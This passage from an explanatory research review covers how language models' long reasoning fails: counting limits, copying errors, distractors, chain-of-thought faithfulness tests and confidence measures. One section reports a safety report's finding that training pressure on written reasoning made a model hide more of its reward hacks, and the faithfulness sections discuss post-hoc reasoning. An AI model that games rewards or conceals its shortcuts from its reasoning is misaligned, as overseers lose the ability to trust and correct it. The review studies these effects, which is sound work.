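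Voting worked much better here than in the running-sum task, perhaps because all the samples in that task shared one long history. The million-step result shows that GPT-4.1 mini could make the individual moves, and that the difficulty lay in making all of them in succession. It doesn't show that the model could solve the puzzle alone.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still dropped sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%. As the table for Tower of Hanoi shows, a model that applies the right method with a small, constant error rate also collapses suddenly if each increase in size doubles the number of steps. Utsho and colleagues use the same compounding formula to explain why long solutions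 fail. But they also argue that sudden collapses point to brittle shortcuts because genuine step-by-step reasoning would get worse gradually, which doesn't follow if errors compound. A better test is to plot accuracy against the number of steps and see whether it falls faster than compounding predicts.

### Counting identical items

In at least one task, counting, accuracy falls as the length increases. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. A model's counting capacity (called Stable Counting Capacity in an earlier version, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*) is the length up to which its answer is exactly right more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5's was 317.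 Between the earliest and latest models, the median rose 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models can take in grew about 80-fold.

These failures don't look like compounding errors. If a model with a capacity of 50 made counting slips at a constant rate, its accuracy would fall from 80% at 16 items to 20% at 116. Measured accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a span of about a tenth of the capacity, which would be five items for such a model. The wrong answers also follow patterns. Many are round numbers, and some are off by exactly 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors beyond its limit.

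Dai and Fan compared 77 models with thinking switched on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although thinking used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They argue that a written note is useful only if the model can tell which part of the input the note refers to. In the running-sum task, each total stands next to the word that produced it. In a row of identical letters, nothing marks the place where a note like "20 so far" applies, so the model can't easily resume from there.

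Dai and Fan found that thinking helped models much more with tracking swaps than with counting. In the swap task, models tracked four objects through a list of distinct swaps and could write down the order after each one. Thinking increased the length that models could handle in 12 of 13 cases, by a median factor of 4.6, but increased counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07.

The limit on counting depends on how the items appear. One model counted to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only to 19 when section signs did. The limit doesn't follow from the theorems about fixed depth, which allow counting. In six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, Dai and Fan found that a simple probe could read the count from the hidden states. When the number of items exceeded a model's capacity, the signal in the early layers still rose with the true number, though less steeply, while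 the signal in the last layer fell. The model therefore still had some information about the count when it gave a wrong answer, but not an exact count.

Dai and Fan now present the link between counting capacity and performance on longer, more realistic work as a hypothesis. Counting capacity correlates with a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a task AI agents can complete, even after allowing for general ability, but that result covers 24 models and came from a search through 66 benchmarks. The earlier version of their paper concluded that models count with a limited set of internal states, much as people count on their fingers, and that other demanding tasks use up the same resource. When Dai and Fan repeated the tests of two simultaneous tasks more carefully, they found such interference for only one type of extra task in each of two models.

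### Tasks that need more kinds of memory

The amount of information that a model must keep track of matters as well as the number of steps. Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested this with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them:

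| Level | Memory needed |
|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed amount, however long the string |
| Context-free | A stack, where the machine can reach only the item on top |
| Context-sensitive | A tape whose length is proportional to the string's |
| Recursively enumerable | A tape of unlimited length |

For example, checking that a string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's requires a stack or something equivalent, because a machine with fixed memory can't do it for every length. The benchmark has 115 tasks in which models must recognise or produce strings, and it checks the steps they write as well as their final answers.

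Performance fell as the level rose, and Dong and colleagues trace many failures to deep nesting and the need to retain information over a long stretch. Longer reasoning kept improving the results, with no clear ceiling, but they estimate that making the models reliable this way would take far too much computation. They conclude that the models can do these tasks, but inefficiently. Tasks at the higher levels also require longer reasoning, so the results don't fully separate the effects of memory and length.

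## Where errors begin in a written chain of reasoning

The compounding formula gives every step the same chance of error, but a few kinds of step cause most of the errors. Once a chain contains a mistake, later steps may build on it, and self-conditioning may add further errors. Researchers therefore trace a failure back to the first wrong token and look for what caused it.

### Copying the wrong item

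Li and colleagues tested four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B) on seven tasks that can be made longer without changing the method. The models had to track a coin through a list of flips, join the last letters of words, multiply large numbers, add and subtract long lists of numbers, count objects, and trace two short Python programs without running them. They wrote ordinary step-by-step solutions, without the long chains of a reasoning model. For each task, the researchers listed five to nine possible kinds of error and classified each failure by its first mistake.

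In the coin task, each problem lists sentences such as "Ethan flips", and the model writes one step for each person. In a step, it can name the wrong person, misreport what that person did, start from the wrong side of the coin, or get the result of the action wrong. With 50 people, Qwen2.5-7B got 46.2% of the problems right, and 78.6% of its errors were wrong names. The name has no effect on the coin, but it marks the model's place in the list, so a wrong name probably means the model skipped or repeated someone. The table shows the main kinds of error for Qwen2.5-7B on four of the tasks.

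| Task | Accuracy | Main kinds of error | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 coin flips | 46.2% | Wrong name | 78.6% |
| Multiplying a three-digit by a six-digit number | 40.0% | Wrong or skipped digit, wrong number of zeros | 96.3% |
| Adding and subtracting 50 numbers | 41.0% | Plus copied as minus, or the reverse | 76.3% |
| Counting 30 objects | 52.0% | Wrong name | 96.2% |

Most of these errors are failures to copy the right item from the problem. In the multiplication task, all other errors, including wrong products and sums, made up only 3.7% of the total. Where errors occur also depends on the model. On the coin task, 72.4% of Llama 3 8B's errors came at the end, when it worked out which side the coin landed on and then wrote the opposite in its conclusion.

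As the problems got longer, the main kinds of error became much more common, while the others together changed little. If every kind had a fixed chance of occurring at each step, all of them should have become more common. Copying probably gets harder as the list grows, because the model has to pick one name out of 50 instead of 10. But the counts may exaggerate the difference between the kinds, since a frequent early mistake leaves fewer chains in which a rarer kind could be the first error.

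### The right answer is often present too

To see what the model was computing when it wrote a wrong name, Li and colleagues used the logit lens, which reads a hidden state as a word prediction. It takes the conversion into token probabilities that normally follows the last layer and applies it to a hidden state h from an earlier layer, or to the output of a single attention head:

p = softmax(h × W)

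W is the table of learned numbers the model uses to score tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method can miss information that earlier layers store in a different form.

When Qwen2.5-7B was about to write a wrong name, the right name was usually a strong candidate too. Between layers 20 and 26 of 28, both names rose from below 10,000th place in the vocabulary to the top ten. In two attention heads that help write the answer, the wrong name had an average rank of 2.5 and the right name 4.3. Six of the ten heads that contributed most to writing wrong names were also among the top ten for right names. The heads that write the answer therefore seem to work much the same way whether the name is right or wrong, which suggests that the error starts earlier.

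The researchers then silenced each head in turn. A few heads near the start of the network were necessary for any sensible answer. Few of the others supported both right and wrong names. Silencing any one of four heads, three of them in the first layer, raised the right name's probability by about 0.6 on average. Because the researchers had found these heads using only ten errors, they tested single heads on new cases from the coin and multiplication tasks. Silencing a single head corrected many of the errors and left most correct predictions unchanged. In the corrected coin cases, 14 of the 15 most important heads were the same as when the model was right with no head silenced.

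Li and colleagues conclude that some of the model's attention heads help produce the right answer, but others amplify a wrong answer and suppress the right one. If so, the model makes these errors despite being able to reach the right answer. The researchers suggest that the harmful heads follow local patterns, such as repeating a recent item, but they haven't shown this.

### Repairing the chain while the model writes

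The researchers built an automatic repair method from these findings. It measures the entropy of each prediction,

H = −Σ p log p

which is 0 when the model is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. When H exceeds 0.3, a small language model picks three heads from a list of eight to ten. The software silences each of them in turn and keeps the token that wins a majority vote. In another version, an oracle that knows the correct solution marks the errors, replacing the entropy test. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks. Qwen3-8B had longer problems on three of them, so its row isn't comparable with the others.

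| Model | No repair | Automatic detection | Errors marked by the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, automatic repair gained 6.8 points and the oracle version gained 19.6. Both silence heads in the same way and differ only in where they do it, so the 12.8-point gap comes from not knowing where the errors are. Errors are hard to detect partly because the model usually produced wrong names with high confidence. In the coin task, its wrong tokens had an average entropy of 0.097, so at most about a third of them can have exceeded the threshold of 0.3. Automatic repair achieved 37% of the oracle version's gain on that task.

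The model could not reach 61.3% in practice, because the oracle needs the solution. Even with the errors marked, the model failed 38.7% of the problems. Llama 3 8B scored 0% on multiplication both without repair and with the oracle. There may have been no working route to the answer for the repair to restore.

Automatic repair also gained 4.4 points with Qwen2.5-14B and 4.0 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model whose answers became 13.6% shorter. It gained less than two points with both models tested on a set of long word problems, which are closer to ordinary use. Nobody has shown that the same competition causes errors in much larger models.

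### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

The entropy of a single token measures how uncertain a model is at one moment. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tracked uncertainty across whole chains and described two patterns of failure. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on a path, and signs of failure accumulate until the end of the chain.

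To tell these apart, they trained a simple classifier to predict a wrong final answer from the token probabilities in the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and from the whole chain. Their measure, PR-AUC, is high when the classifier finds most of the failures with few false alarms. They then compared

Δ = PR-AUC(best early portion) − PR-AUC(whole chain)

The commitment point is the point in the chain where prediction works best. If a model commits early, the later text should only add noise, so Δ should be positive. If uncertainty persists, the whole chain should predict best, so Δ should be negative.

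Thoria and colleagues classified 23 combinations of models and tests, 14 as committed and nine as persistent, and their predictions held in 20. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they used the same curves to classify each combination and to test the predictions. A combination needed a positive Δ to count as committed, so all 14 committed cases have one. Choosing the best of several early portions also makes a positive Δ more likely. The average Δ was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the committed cases were statistically compatible with no difference.

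The pattern also depended on the task. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama 3.1 8B appeared to commit early, but it stayed uncertain on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems.

Thoria and colleagues sampled 15 answers to each of a set of graduate-level science questions from three models, one they had classified as committed and two as persistent. For all three, disagreement between answers predicted failure far better than token uncertainty did, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 against 0.42. If a model commits to the same wrong path every time, it should keep giving the same wrong answer, and comparing its answers shouldn't reveal the failure. The committed model's wrong answers varied enough for the comparison to be useful, though the study tested only one such model.

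### A wrong plan with correct arithmetic

Sometimes every statement in a failed chain is true. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) used software to check the equations that LLaMA-2-7B-chat wrote for GSM8K problems. The software found no false equation in 67.1% of the model's failures. In 17.0% the first equation was false, and in 15.9% the first false equation came later.

One of the problems concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The correct answer is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars, but the model wrote:

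16 × 3 = 48

48 − 3 = 45

45 − 4 = 41

2 × 41 = 82

All four equations are correct, so checking the arithmetic can't reveal the error. It begins at the first step, which multiplies the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, although nothing in the problem calls for that. Hegde trained a detector on several signs of internal consistency, such as whether each number came from the problem or an earlier step. It flagged only 12% of the failures that carried out a wrong plan correctly, a lower rate than the 18.3% of correct solutions it flagged by mistake.

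These proportions are weak evidence about current models because they come from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model that solved only 27.8% of the test problems. They also don't contradict the findings on copying errors, because the tasks differed. Li and colleagues showed the models examples of a standard solution method, which left little room for a wrong plan, whereas a word problem requires the model to choose the operations itself.

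### Shortcuts in arithmetic

A model may choose the wrong operations because it relies on a shortcut that usually works, such as ignoring the order of the numbers. Suppose a = 3 + 4 and b = a − 2. A model can find b without working out a, by combining the numbers as they come (3 + 4 − 2 = 5). The shortcut fails if b = 9 − a, because the model has to subtract the whole of a to get 2.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) reports evidence that a small GPT-2-type model used a shortcut to solve arithmetic problems without written steps. Activation patching showed that the model depended on a variable's value only when it had to subtract the variable from a number. In other cases it chained the numbers directly, and changing the order of the statements hardly mattered. Writing down the variable's value would remove the need for the shortcut, but only if the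 model then used that value.

Larger open models can also have trouble when the order of the numbers matters. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that some models added perfectly but got only about half as many subtractions right. Models trained to follow instructions subtracted about as accurately as they added, so the difficulty was not built into the architecture.

### One irrelevant sentence

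An irrelevant detail can also change the plan. Suppose Janet's problem included the sentence "Two of the eggs she sells are brown." The colour doesn't affect the answer, but a model that uses every number it is given might calculate (16 − 3 − 4 − 2) × 2 = 14.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced failures like this inside the 80-layer model Llama 3.3 70B. They argue that the model first strips away the story, then chooses the operations, then fills in the numbers, and finally computes the result. A probe could detect names and objects from the story until about layer 22, and the numbers became readable at layer 40. Qu and Gomes attribute the choice of operations to the layers from about 22 to 36.

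To find where in the model the irrelevant sentence causes the error, researchers wrote a harmless version of each distracting problem, with the same numbers in a neutral description. They then replaced the hidden states of the distracting text with those of the harmless text. Doing this at layers up to 22 fully restored the probability of the right answer. By layer 36, recovery had fallen to 0.10, so the model had already taken a wrong plan from the distracting text.

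Next they looked at the moment when the written solution first took up the irrelevant number. For each head in layers 23 to 36, they calculated how much it raised the score of the token that opened that sentence:

contribution = sum over the irrelevant words of (attention to the word × effect of the copied information on the token's score)

The model had 163 attention heads that pushed towards the distraction and 134 that pushed against it. Doubling the output of the 134 corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads. So the model often contained a signal against the wrong plan, but it was too weak to change the outcome.

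But the heads that push towards the distraction also seem to do much of the normal planning. Doubling them corrected 33% of the failures too, and silencing them on ordinary problems that the model had solved cut its accuracy from 100% to 6%. Li and colleagues could silence a harmful head with little damage, but they silenced only one at a time. Qu and Gomes drew their random heads from outside layers 23 to 36, so some of the difference may come from those layers being more sensitive. Still, when they silenced both groups, 91% of the resulting failures involved wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% for random heads.

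### Whether reasoning models ignore distractions

A long chain of thought gives a model more chances to notice that a detail is irrelevant. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

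| Type of model | Number of models | Without the passage | With the passage | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 |

The differences in loss are too small to distinguish from chance, and Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection. But in relative terms, the models that reason by default lost 17% of their correct answers, while those without a reasoning mode lost 31%. The problems with the passage were also longer, which may explain part of the loss.

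When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 58% to 46%, but the final answer still followed from the stated reasoning about as often as before (86% and 85%). As with Janet's eggs, the distracted models usually wrote a coherent solution to the wrong problem.

Reasoning models had a clearer advantage on grade-school problems in Bangla. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that distracting details lowered their scores by 14.2 to 19.9 points, while one small standard model lost 40.7. Quantities that belonged to a related person or object did the most harm. But longer reasoning can also be a sign that a model is being distracted. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models wrote more and answered fewer questions correctly as the irrelevant text became more similar to the question. Making the irrelevant text longer did not make them write more, so they were probably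 treating the similar text as useful information.

### Familiar rules and favourite answers

Models can also use expectations about the world as a shortcut. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models who won a simple football shootout under unusual rules. In one version, a team scores by missing the net. If Team A hits the net with four of its five shots and Team B with two of its five, Team B wins 3–1. A model that counted hits as usual would name the wrong winner in every match except a tie.

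Models without special reasoning training did about as well when teams earned ice creams or cars instead of points. Rewarding misses lowered their accuracy more, with Gemma 2 27B falling from 81% to 48%. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra, got every question right under all seven sets of rules. When Albright and colleagues put three solved examples in the prompt, the reasoning models' average fell to 91% in the version that rewards misses. But these questions came from the half that models had found harder, so the examples may not have caused the drop.

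The reasoning models' perfect scores show that they can set aside a familiar rule when the task is short. Harder logic problems reveal a different shortcut, a tendency to favor one answer. In a 2-SAT problem, every condition has the form "either a is false or b is true", and the model must determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Computers solve such problems quickly by following chains of implications.

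*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) tested models on pairs of problems, one satisfiable and one not, so a model that always answers "satisfiable" gets half the problems right but never both in a pair. Claude Opus 4 drifted towards this answer and got almost no pairs right when they had more than ten variables. GPT-5 stayed consistent up to 50 variables, the largest size tested.

Es-Sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, also checked the values that models gave to support the answer "satisfiable". On solvable problems with 50 conditions, GPT-OSS 120B gave the right verdict every time, but its values satisfied all the conditions in only 8.3% of cases. On unsolvable problems, the share of correct verdicts fell from 91.7% with five conditions to 40% with 100. The model's perfect score on the solvable problems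 was therefore due in large part to a preference for answering "satisfiable".

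## Whether the written steps determine the answer

The first wrong token in a chain of thought may not affect the answer, because the model may correct the mistake before answering or reach the answer some other way. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of recovery. In some chains, the model points out its mistake and fixes it. In others, the mistake disappears, and nothing in the text explains how the model got the right answer.

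A sound chain of reasoning can also end in a wrong answer, as many of Llama 3 8B's did on the coin task. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026) describes a single case in which QwQ-32B correctly ruled out 34 as the answer to a competition problem and then submitted 34.

A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that the answer causally depends on the written steps. Although the steps come before the answer, a model may have settled on the answer from the start and then written reasons that lead to it. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning and test for it by changing the chain and checking whether the answer changes.

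### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a chain

Most current tests go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a chat model with 175 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions, with chains that averaged four sentences. They then altered the chains in four ways:

- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once.
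- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model continue, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information.
- They replaced the whole chain with dots, in case the benefit came only from the extra computation.

The table gives results for five of the eight sets of questions. The first two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or altered the chain.

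| Questions | Changed when cut short | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without and with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 28%, 43% |
| Logic exam (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 42%, 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 68%, 71% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | 71%, 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 96%, 96% |

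On the science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer however its written steps were altered. On the algebra problems, the steps often determined the answer. Steps that influence the answer don't necessarily improve it. On the logic exam, they changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

Rewording the written steps made little difference to accuracy, and replacing them with dots brought no gain. However, filler numbers did help a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, with two-hop questions. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their written steps on most of the tasks, and that models relied less on them when addition problems were easier. This is probably because a model has less use for written steps when it can answer without them.

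In a different kind of test, also from 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that something in the prompt can bias a model towards an answer while its chain of thought gives other reasons. Anthropic later built on this work by giving models a hint about the answer and checking whether their written reasoning mentioned it.

This test detects influences that the chain leaves out, but it doesn't measure whether the answer depends on the steps that the chain contains. A hint might lead a model to write a particular derivation, and the derivation might then produce the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. To check, its authors took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots:

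F = 1 if the answer changes, and 0 if it stays the same

A score of 1 means that the answer depended on the chain, although the chain didn't mention the hint.

Activation patching can test whether a model uses a particular step, without changing the text. Researchers take hidden states from a run with a different number in that step and insert them into the original run. If the answer changes to match the different number, the model was using the step.

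### How reasoning models handle a corrupted step

Reasoning models write much longer chains, which gives them more room to recover. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (February 2026), using maths, science and logic problems that all the models had already solved. At five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through a correct chain, they altered the text, deleted everything after the change and let the same model continue eight times. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight answers were right.

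The study made seven kinds of changes to the model's reasoning chain. Two were meant to be harmless: adding a correct step written by another model, and paraphrasing the whole chain so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three added a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic.

Most models nearly always recovered from alterations to their reasoning chains, though early alterations did more harm than late ones. In one experiment that altered chains 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B recovered on 99.3% of problems, an 8-billion-parameter model on 94.0% and the smallest model on 65.3%. The smallest model recovered on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's altered chains, and QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% when it continued the smallest model's. Recovery therefore depended much more on which model finished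 the chain than on which one started it.

Recovery often made the chains longer. The table shows the change in length, not counting the inserted text, for eight of the models. In every row, the smallest model has the largest increase.

| Inserted text | Change in length |
|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | −0.3% to +14% |
| Wrong step | +9% to +32% |
| Invented fact | +11% to +66% |
| Random characters | +6% to +111% |
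| Opening of an unrelated chain | +21% to +146% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +53% to +665% |

The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so most of its extra text can't come from fixing mistakes.

After most interventions, the models soon expressed doubt, for example by writing "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Paraphrasing made them express less doubt. Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, but the paraphrased text contained about half that share, and the models continued in the same confident style. Paraphrasing shortened the reasoning chains in seven of the nine models and reduced accuracy more consistently than any other intervention, even though the content stayed the same.

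Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important part of recovery. To test this, they added the word "Wait" after each intervention on the logic problems. When the intervention inserted the opening of an unrelated chain of reasoning, this raised the recovery rate by 7 to 21 points, depending on the intervention's position. It added less than one point after a wrong step and at most three after paraphrasing. Doubt therefore clearly helps a model recover from unrelated reasoning, but the evidence that it helps with wrong steps is weaker, partly because the models already recovered from nearly all of them.

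### How much each step matters

Also in February 2026, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the influence of individual steps in three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters. They corrupted one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", deleted all the later steps and looked at the model's scores for the answer. The lead is the right answer's score minus that of the strongest wrong one. The effect of the corruption is

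effect = 100 × (lead with the full chain − lead with the corrupted chain) / |lead with the full chain|

If the lead falls from 8 to 2, the effect is 75. An effect of 100 means the lead has vanished, and a negative effect means it has grown.

The table shows the average effect on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and on artificial logic problems, along with the step where corruption had the largest effect.

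| Model | Effect, maths | Effect, logic | Peak, maths | Peak, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | 20.6 | Step 6 of 8 | Step 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 | Step 5 of 8 | Step 16 of 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.5 | −52.5 | Step 6 of 8 | Step 11 of 16 |

Ye and colleagues call the peak the reasoning horizon and place it at 70% to 85% of the chain. They report that later steps have little or even negative influence, which suggests that developers could cut them. But the individual peaks range from 63% of the chain to the very end. In two of the three models, influence peaks at the last step of the logic chains, so no decline can follow.

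The method also makes any decline hard to interpret. A late step may have little effect because the model ignores it or because, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, the earlier steps were already enough to determine the answer. An early step's effect may be exaggerated, since corrupting it also removes most of the chain. Cutting the chain at the same place but leaving the last remaining step correct would show how much of the effect comes from the corruption.

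Gemma 2 9B got 99% of the logic problems right, yet the right answer's lead in its scores grew when the researchers corrupted the chain of thought. They interpret this as post-hoc reasoning, in which the chain distracts the model from an answer it has already worked out. But a chain with no influence would have an effect near zero. This large negative effect means the chain does influence the model's scores, by making the right answer less certain.

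### Telling correction from disuse

The two studies seem to disagree. Reasoning models usually recovered from a corrupted step, but in two of the smaller models a corrupted step removed almost all of the right answer's lead in maths. The studies used different models and problems. Von Recum and colleagues also let the models keep writing after the corrupted step, whereas Ye and colleagues made them answer at once.

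Comparing these two conditions in the same model would show whether it recovers the right answer by correcting the error. Suppose eggs sell for $3 each, and researchers change the line "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" in a chain to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs". If the model answers $96, it used the changed line. If it answers $90, it may have corrected the mistake, or it may never have used the line. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

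| Condition | The model uses the line but corrects it in later text | The model doesn't use the line |
|---|---|---|
| Line says 32, model keeps writing | $90 | $90 |
| Line says 32, model answers at once | $96 | $90 |

The second row separates the explanations unless the model can silently correct the number within a forward pass. Deleting the line can help detect such a correction. If a model answers $90 when the line contains 32 but fails when the line is missing, it was probably reading "15 × 2" from the line and recalculating the result. Deletion isn't enough by itself, because a model that normally uses the line may have another way to reach the answer without it.

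Von Recum and colleagues didn't force immediate answers, but their results include a weaker control. In eight of the nine models, the chain grew by 3 to 18 percentage points more after a wrong step than after a correct step from another model. The models also expressed more doubt after wrong steps. They were therefore responding to the mistakes, and at least some of the recoveries were probably real corrections. The results don't show how many answers would have been wrong without those corrections.

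### False claims in the reasoning of coding agents

In longer tasks, many false statements never affect the result. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) studied AI agents that fix bugs and add features in real software projects by submitting a set of code changes, called a patch. Four open reasoning models each attempted the same 100 tasks. Another model extracted 76,537 checkable claims from their reasoning, such as statements about what a function does, and an AI agent compared each claim with the code, the task description and the documentation. After checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated that at least 9.6% of the claims were false.

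Of the 212 successful runs, 205 contained at least one false claim. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 64 tasks, compared with 43 for the older DeepSeek-V3.2, but it made 60% more false claims, partly because it wrote about twice as many claims in total.

False claims can be harmless for either of the reasons in the egg example. In one run, Qwen3.8-27B wrongly assumed that a software library treats versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then corrected itself when its own check failed. In another, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made a false statement about how a program names its existing workarounds for particular websites. The patch only added a new workaround, and the statement was true of that one, so the mistake made no difference.

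To find the claims that did cause harm, Wang and colleagues worked out how to repair each of the 188 failed patches and searched the reasoning for false claims connected to the defects. They found 182 such claims, only about one in 26 of the false claims in failed runs, spread across 127 runs. They then replayed each run to just before the agent submitted its patch, told the agent what was wrong with one claim and asked it to revise.

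The agent fixed the connected defect in 162 of the 182 cases (89.0%), but only 34 of the revised patches passed more tests, and only 21 completed the task (11.5%). Some patches had other defects, and the tests didn't cover all of the repairs. One defect the tests didn't cover came from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had to reserve certain forum tags for privileged users and guessed that the check should be case-sensitive. The forum converts every tag to lower case, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing "LOCKED".

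The revisions were small, changing a median of 13 lines compared with 101 in the original patches, which suggests that the agents were acting on the corrections. The replays therefore show that correcting a claim is usually enough to get its defect fixed. They are weaker evidence that the false claim caused the defect, because the correction came after the patch was written and also pointed the agent towards the problem. A fairer comparison would include replays in which the agent is asked to revise without being corrected, or is given a correction to an irrelevant claim.

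In the other 61 failed runs, the researchers found no false claim directly linked to a defect. Sometimes the reasoning was sound and the model made its mistake while editing. Once, Qwen3.6-27B wrote part of a patch by hand and gave the length of a new file as 77 lines when it had 81. The submitted file was missing its ending, and the program no longer built.

### Training that made shortcuts less visible

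Training can also weaken the connection between what a model does and what it writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect from a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. It tracks reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of these shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

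In a run that didn't contribute to any production model, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, so the pressure probably caused the decline. Deleting or corrupting steps might not reveal such a change, because the answer can still depend on written steps that omit the shortcut.

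## How a model arrives at its stated confidence

Like a chain of thought, a model's stated confidence ("I'm 95% sure") may have little to do with the computation that produced its answer. Researchers compare this stated number with two other signals that people also call confidence to find out where it comes from.

### Three measures of confidence

Token probability comes from the forward passes that produce the answer. If the answer has L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, then

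P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

A model's probability for an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer whose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 gets 0.54. Longer answers tend to get lower products, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. Token probability also depends on wording. If a model splits nearly all its probability between "Ono" and "Yoko Ono", neither gets a high probability, though either would be right.

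P(True) takes an extra pass. The model sees the question and its own answer, and has to say whether the answer is correct. Researchers compare the scores s of the two possible replies:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_False − s_True))

If "True" scores one point higher than "False", P(True) is 0.73.

Verbal confidence is the confidence the model states in its text. Many companies don't show users token probabilities, so verbal confidence is often the only one of the three available.

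### Good ranking with bad calibration

Suppose a model gets five of ten questions right but always states a confidence of at least 90%. Each value in the last column is 10 × (stated percentage − 90) + 5.

| Stated confidence | Result | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 95% |
| 98% | Right | 85% |
| 97% | Right | 75% |
| 96% | Right | 65% |
| 95% | Wrong | 55% |
| 94% | Right | 45% |
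| 93% | Wrong | 35% |
| 92% | Wrong | 25% |
| 91% | Wrong | 15% |
| 90% | Wrong | 5% |

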